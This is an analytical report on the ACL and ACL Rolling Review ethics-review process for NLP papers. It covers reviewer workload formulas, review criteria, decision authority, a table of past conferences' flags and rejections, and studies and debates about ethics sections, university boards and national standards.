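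The choice affects how many ethics reviewers a cycle needs. ACL's recommendations contain a formula for this, but it does not match the figures printed beside it. In the past, about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review, and each ethics reviewer handles 2.5 papers on average. At that rate, a cycle with 5,000 submissions would have 200 papers to review and need 80 reviewers. ACL also recommends planning for a rate of 5%, which would require 100 reviewers.

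The formula, however, puts the number of reviewers between 0.02*X*/2.5 and 0.03*X*/2.5, where *X* is the number of submissions. For 5,000 submissions, this gives 40 to 60 people, enough to review only 2% or 3% of the papers at the stated workload. If 200 papers needed review, 60 reviewers would have to take more than three each, and 40 would have to take five. ACL advises chairs to assign each person at most two to four papers, depending on the cycle. Chairs who rely on the formula could therefore run short of reviewers even in an ordinary cycle, and would do better to calculate from the 4% or 5% rate.

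At the 4% rate, two reviews per paper would double the requirement to 160 people, close to the 2025 handbook's target of at least 150 active ethics reviewers. Chairs cannot count on everyone listed in OpenReview, the platform that ARR uses, because it carries ethics reviewers over from one cycle to the next whether or not they are available.

The cycles have also grown. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) says it received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. At the 4% rate, 680 of them would need an ethics review. Giving each of those papers one review would take 272 people, while the formula gives 136 to 204 people. ARR has capped submissions from October 2026 at the number its reviewers can handle, which should also limit the demand for ethics reviewers.

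### What an ethics reviewer assesses

The ethics reviewer's main task is to decide whether the paper has a "substantial ethical issue". ACL Rolling Review defines this as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms of NLP or CL [computational linguistics] research", and adds that norms evolve.

The test is comparative, so a risk that most NLP papers share would not count, however serious. This keeps ethics reviewers from holding one author responsible for a practice common across the field, but it also means they can do little about a harmful practice once it has become normal. They also have to know what is normal, which is hard on unsettled questions such as collecting text from websites.

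Ethics reviewers may consult the supplementary material and the authors' checklist, but the paper should stand on its own. They do not check equations, experimental design or grammar. They tie each issue to the code and suggest what the authors could do about it. If no part of the code fits, they should consider whether the community regards the matter as a problem.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) expects authors to uphold the broad principles of the code even if their country has not ratified the human rights convention. The rule against relying on national law therefore does not let authors defend anything their own country allows. For a paper that could expose gay people where the law punishes them, ARR suggests that an ethics reviewer might refer the authors to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

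ARR illustrates these rules with invented reviews. In one example of a sound review, researchers used an account with false information to deceive a website's moderators and reach private posts. They then released the posts with the usernames still in them, without permission from the site or consent from its users. The ethics reviewer cites the principles on authorised access (2.8) and privacy (1.6). The reviewer says the authors should document whether and how they obtained permission, and how they will remove personal information before releasing the data.

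This review has the required form, but its remedy is mild. If the authors deceived the moderators, they have no permission that they could document. Bender and Fort also warned that writing about a privacy violation cannot remedy it.

In one example of a faulty review, the ethics reviewer complains that the authors paid their annotators less than £8.91 an hour, then the minimum wage in the United Kingdom, and so violated principle 3.3 on working life. The principle is relevant, but the British minimum wage does not apply worldwide. ARR suggests asking whether the authors paid at least "a local living minimum wage". In another faulty review, the reviewer writes only that the work will bias medical diagnoses. ARR calls this a good statement of the problem, but the reviewer does not connect it to the code or tell the authors how to correct it.

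ACL's guidance is less consistent on how far ethics reviewers should take future uses of research into account. ARR's guidelines let them fault authors for not considering how people might apply the work. The ACL Ethics Committee's advice to organisers excludes future uses "beyond what authors discuss", although the committee also wants submissions to cover potential misuse adequately. Taken literally, the exclusion would benefit authors who say nothing about applications. Authors are safer following ARR's guidelines, since those are the ones ethics reviewers receive.

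### Who makes the decision

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) runs ethics review in parallel with ordinary reviewing, and the ordinary reviewers cannot see the ethics reviews. According to ARR, reviewers and area chairs should finish their work after flagging a paper without considering the ethical issue further. Their scores should therefore reflect only the paper's other qualities, so that the same fault does not count against the authors twice.

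ACL gives somewhat different advice in its general recommendations. It says that having an ethics committee should not discourage reviewers or area chairs from deciding to reject a paper on ethical grounds. The ethics chairs of ACL-IJCNLP 2021 had taken the same position when they deferred to an area chair who had decided to reject a paper on those grounds. Under ARR's more specific rule, an area chair with an ethical objection should flag the paper and leave the objection out of the meta-review.

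The ethics reviewers recommend that the paper be accepted, revised or rejected on ethical grounds. ACL Rolling Review reserves the right to reject papers on these grounds, but it does not choose which papers to publish. After receiving their reviews, authors can revise the paper for another cycle or commit it to a conference, whose program chairs decide whether to accept it. Only then can anyone accept a paper conditionally and check whether the authors have made the required changes.

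For its 2025 meeting, ACL planned for the ethics chairs to send their recommendations to the program chairs and area chairs at least 48 hours before authors learned the decisions. Two days is enough time to stop a paper or attach a condition, but leaves little time to question the authors about a disputed point.

Program chairs can also reach a different conclusion from the ethics reviewers. According to ACL, authors committed seven papers with serious ethical issues to its 2024 meeting. The conference rejected four, possibly for scientific reasons, and accepted two for the main programme and one for Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that are not in the main programme.

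Sometimes the ethics chairs do not know whether anyone used their reviews. The ethics chair of EACL 2026 worked mainly with a contact at ARR and met the program chairs only after authors had received their decisions. The program chairs then said that they had accepted no papers conditionally. In remarks collected by ACL, the ethics chair said only that some area chairs might have taken the ethics reviews into account.

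## What the record shows and what critics say

The ACL Ethics Committee collects figures from the ethics chairs of past conferences, mainly so that future chairs can estimate their workload. ACL publishes them in a single table. These are the conferences with figures, with the share of flags that led to a review added:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Share reviewed | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
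|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 72% | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 79% | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 27% | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 29% | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 100% | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 14% | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 20% | 47 | blank |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 59% | 36 | 10 |
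| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

At ACL 2024, one flag in seven led to a review. ARR's ethics chairs had complained in February 2024 that most flags came without a usable reason. ACL 2025 had a third fewer flags than ACL 2024 but almost three times as many reviews. Better flagging could explain this change, but so could a lower bar for sending papers to review. Of the 154 papers reviewed for ACL 2025, the chairs found no real issue in 24 and only minor ones in 68.

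Comparisons between rows are risky because the chairs did not all count the same things:

- EMNLP 2021 has 145 conditional acceptances but only 76 reviews. The chairs may have set conditions for papers without a full review, but the table does not explain it.
- At EMNLP 2022, the 44 reviewed papers were 15 conditional acceptances and 29 papers accepted with ethics comments that nobody followed up. The chairs therefore seem to have counted only papers that the conference accepted.
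- The EMNLP 2023 row has two rejections, but the chairs remark that in the end they rejected no paper for ethical reasons. Their 83 reviews also include 13 papers that authors withdrew or the organisers rejected without review.
- For ACL 2024, the 51 "conditional acceptances" are papers with minor or major issues, so they do not show how many authors had to make changes. The four rejections may have been for scientific reasons.

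ACL advises chairs to record whether they rejected a paper for ethical reasons alone or also for scientific ones, but the table has one column for both kinds of rejection. The rows for ACL 2022 and 2023, NAACL 2022 and 2024, and EACL 2025 contain no counts, and EMNLP 2025 and ACL 2026 have no rows.

Despite these faults, the table supports the conclusion that ethics review very rarely keeps a paper out. Even if every paper counted in the last column had been rejected on ethical grounds, the total would be 26 across nine conferences.

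The table does not show whether the reviews improved the papers. According to ACL's handbook, the ethics chairs of the 2025 meeting were to write a one-page report, for the executive and a public blog, on their statistics and lessons. The Ethics Committee's March 2026 report, published by ACL, covers new members, teaching materials and an award for social impact, but does not assess the review process.

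### Mistaken flags and the burden on reviewers

The ethics chairs of ACL-IJCNLP 2021 reported to the ACL executive that they received 247 papers. Of these, 50 reached them by mistake, with either no reason given or one unrelated to ethics. Authors withdrew another 13 after seeing their ordinary reviews. That leaves 184 papers, 11 fewer than in the committee's table, though the chairs call their figures approximate.

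About 115 of the remaining papers had only common, fixable problems. The chairs wrote standard texts for these on dual use, crowd workers' pay, privacy and copyright, and used one reviewer instead of two. They handled some papers themselves when the conference was likely to reject those papers anyway. Roughly 70 papers, fewer than a third of those flagged, needed two ethics reviewers. The chairs wrote that they did not have nearly enough reviewers to assign two to every correctly flagged paper.

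The chairs were also short of time, because the organisers had drawn up the conference schedule without ethics review in mind. The chairs received the flagged papers on 25 March and the tentative decisions on 23 April, and then had three days to return their own. The submission software made this harder by hiding information once a deadline had passed, so the chairs relied on spreadsheets that did not always match the software's records. Three years later, the organisers of LREC-COLING 2024, a joint conference on language resources and computational linguistics, had similar trouble. According to ACL, they had to copy flagged papers into a separate track by hand, and the ethics reviewers could not see the ordinary reviewers' objections.

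The 2021 chairs recommended that area chairs flag papers while assigning reviewers, and ARR now collects many flags at that stage. ARR later issued guidance to address false flags.

There is less evidence that ethics review slows research. At ACL-IJCNLP 2021 it ran mostly alongside the ordinary process. For the 28 conditionally accepted papers, authors had from 5 May until 1 June, the normal deadline for final versions, to make changes. They learned the result six days later. The extra work fell mainly on the chairs and reviewers.

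Discouraging flags may also keep a reviewer from raising a valid but vague worry. Such cases don't appear in the counts, so ethics reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged papers to find them.

### What authors write in their ethics sections

In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, Benotti and Blackburn (2022) found that 90 of the 572 long papers ACL accepted in 2021 (15.7%) had an ethics section. A year later the figure was 141 of 604 (23.3%). Benotti and Blackburn read the 90 sections and found that 74% mentioned benefits of the research, 52% mentioned possible harms and 23% mentioned harms to vulnerable groups. They did not judge how well the sections dealt with these topics.

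At least one reviewer had flagged 48 of the 90 papers for ethics review. In their ethics sections, 69% of the flagged papers discussed harms, compared with 43% of the others, and 38% discussed vulnerable groups, compared with 12%. Flagged papers also had longer ethics sections, averaging 46 lines compared with 26. The percentages for harms contain a small error, because they work out to about 51 sections and the study's table has 47. Even if the whole error is in the figure for flagged papers, the gap is still 60% to 43%.

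Benotti and Blackburn suggest that ethics review may help researchers think more deeply about these questions. Their data cannot establish this, because reviewers flagged papers in which they saw a risk, and those papers probably had more harms to discuss from the start. The chairs also dismissed many flags as mistakes, so some of the flagged papers may never have had an ethics review.

Review must have changed some sections, since a conditional acceptance could require authors to discuss a harm they had left out. But Benotti and Blackburn read only the published versions. Comparing those with the original submissions would show how much authors added after review, though not whether they had thought harder or merely complied.

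A fifth of the sections mentioned neither benefits nor harms. Most of these were what Benotti and Blackburn call "disclaimers", short statements that the work carried no risk, that the annotators had received fair pay or that a board had approved the study. They don't object to disclaimers themselves, but worry that supervisors will teach them to new doctoral students as a template. They had also heard colleagues dismiss the exercise as a waste of research time.

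They answer that many authors do have something specific to say. One paper criticised benchmarks for measuring bias, and its authors acknowledged that the criticism might put people off testing their models at all. Benotti and Blackburn doubt that compulsory sections would help and would rather let authors ask for an ethics review of their own paper.

Conferences have kept the section optional, unlike the Responsible NLP checklist. The ACL Ethics Committee had avoided a checklist in its own guidelines for authors. In ACL's reports for early 2022, it argued that people can follow a checklist blindly and still overlook ethical problems. ARR asks authors on its form where they discuss risks, but they can answer by pointing to two perfunctory lines.

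In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger set of ethics statements, 1,580 in all, from the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive of papers. They extracted the concerns that authors raised, had promising results in automating this step, and compared the concerns with those of 200 survey respondents. The collection could help show whether disclaimers have spread, but like the earlier study, it covers only what authors chose to write, so a harm that few statements mention may still be common.

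### What members asked for

The ACL Ethics Committee surveyed the society's members for about five weeks in early 2022. In *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing*, Benotti, Fort and colleagues (2023) report the answers to one of the survey's eight main questions, which was about the committee's most urgent tasks. Half of the respondents wanted more resources and discussion to raise awareness of ethical issues and clarify the review policies. Training materials for authors and reviewers came up in 36% of the answers, and more outreach in 26%.

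ACL's *Plenary* (2023), the programme entry for the committee's presentation of the survey at ACL's 2023 meeting, described the results as a mandate for more training. The evidence for a mandate is weak. Benotti and colleagues do not say how many members replied, and people who already cared about ethics were probably more likely to reply. The committee planned its first tutorial, at EACL 2023, for up to 100 people, but ACL reports that about 20 came.

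Wanting training also does not imply support for rejecting papers. According to ACL's list of the survey questions, the committee asked separately whether ethics review should be able to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds. It also asked whether some applications of NLP should not be researched. The committee archived its full survey report with the tutorial materials.

### Whether university boards already do this work

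After the business meeting at NAACL 2021, several researchers said that US review boards made the ACL's ethics review unnecessary. In reply, Rogers and colleagues cited, among other things, a count of approvals.

In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched NLP papers for terms such as "IRB", "ethics committee" and "consent form". Even among papers published since 2016, fewer than 1.3% had sought ethics approval.

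That percentage alone proves little, because many NLP papers involve no human participants and need no approval. The results for more sensitive topics are stronger evidence. At ACL 2020, one of 42 papers on resources and evaluation had approval, as did three of 24 on computational social science. Santy and colleagues also examined 58 papers with approval by hand. The approval covered collecting data in 24 papers, annotating data in 20, scraping text from the web in seven, reusing existing data in one and a whole system in one. Boards therefore rarely reviewed the scraped datasets and finished systems that ethics reviewers at conferences often have to judge.

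The count may be too low because some authors had approval without mentioning it, though Santy and colleagues think this very unlikely. It may also be too high, since 29 of the 210 papers they found up to 2019 mentioned only a consent form and no ethics board.

Rogers and colleagues add that some boards lack the expertise to check whether a project is legal, and that readers often cannot tell what a particular board examined. Together these points rebut the claim that university boards make conference review unnecessary, but they do not show that conference reviewers, who see the work only after it is finished, judge it better than university boards do.

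### Whether the ACL should be a gatekeeper

Leins and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2020. They doubted that the ACL should act as an ethical gatekeeper, or had the resources to do so, and questioned whether ethics could resolve complex political problems. They compared NLP with virology. When the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make bird flu spread between ferrets, his government required him to get an export licence before publishing the work. The ACL has no legal power to impose such a requirement.

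Leins and colleagues wanted conferences to consider ethics, and they called EMNLP 2020's policy an important first step. They preferred documentation to prohibition, with a data statement for each new dataset and perhaps a structured risk assessment for each release of code or a model.

What happened at ACL-IJCNLP 2021 partly supports their doubts about resources. The ethics chairs and program chairs were unsure who should handle papers submitted to several venues at once, and who should check whether authors could legally redistribute a dataset. In ACL's reports, the ethics chairs recommended leaving legal liability for data with the authors, because ethics reviewers could not be expected to know copyright law.

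The same chairs firmly defended the ACL's standing to judge ethics, arguing that an ethical problem is a flaw in method, as relevant to a paper's validity as an error in a proof. They therefore thought ordinary reviewers should feel free to reject a paper for it. In ACL's *Ethics Reviewers* (2021), they hoped that all reviewers would eventually become competent in ethics and make a separate committee obsolete. ARR has since taken the opposite approach and keeps ethics out of the ordinary scores.

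Other critics appeal to academic freedom. In a 2021 paper that Bender summarises, Dimitrios Tsarapatsanis and Nikolaos Aletras, who work on legal text, want decisions about research to weigh academic freedom against values such as privacy. They also warn of a "threat of moralism", the belief that research should have substantive ethical goals beyond the disinterested pursuit of knowledge. Bender replies that publication venues exist to judge academic quality, that ethical practice and scientific validity almost never conflict, and that academic freedom carries a responsibility for academic integrity.

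Bender's reply works well for most of the faults that ethics reviewers find. A paper that hides how its authors obtained their data, or claims that a system works for everyone after testing it on one group, is also bad science. Her reply works less well when reviewers object to the purpose of the research. A model that accurately predicted prison terms from data everyone had agreed to share could be scientifically sound and still be something courts should not use. Rejecting a paper about that model would require a moral judgement that reviewers have no special authority to make.

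The small number of rejections suggests that conferences seldom turn papers down on ethical grounds. Some researchers may still avoid a topic for fear of an ethics review, and the rejection counts would not show this.

### Standards that differ between countries

The ACL has members all over the world, so it must also decide whose standards to apply. Rogers and colleagues give the example of France, where automated analysis of court decisions that identifies the judges or clerks is a crime. Researchers elsewhere may be free to do the same work.

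By Bender's account, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argue that because values in NLP are diverse, the community should default to the most permissive position on any disputed issue. Rogers and colleagues instead propose a shared minimum. Authors could defend their work under their own country's rules only if those rules were at least as strict as the minimum. The permissive default is simpler, but it would make the weakest national protections the standard for everyone. ARR's guidance is closer to the shared minimum, with the ACL Code of Ethics in place of national law. Because the code is so general, reviewers still have to decide what the minimum is in each case.

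Customs differ between countries, as laws do. In the study by Benotti and Blackburn, 21 of the 231 papers with a first author in China had an ethics section, and reviewers had flagged 15 of those 21. Of the 168 papers with a first author in the United States, 42 had an ethics section, and reviewers had flagged 24 of those. Only six unflagged papers from China therefore had an ethics section, compared with 18 from the United States. These numbers are small and do not show that researchers in either country behaved more ethically. Papers from the United States also contained a considerable share of the disclaimers, and roughly half of the ethics sections from each country discussed harms.

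Authors used to writing such sections may find it easier to satisfy reviewers, so it matters who the reviewers are. NAACL 2021's ethics committee had members in 22 countries, but 25 members worked in Europe, the United States or Canada and only six in Asia. At ACL's meeting that summer, 40% of the long papers had a first author in China.
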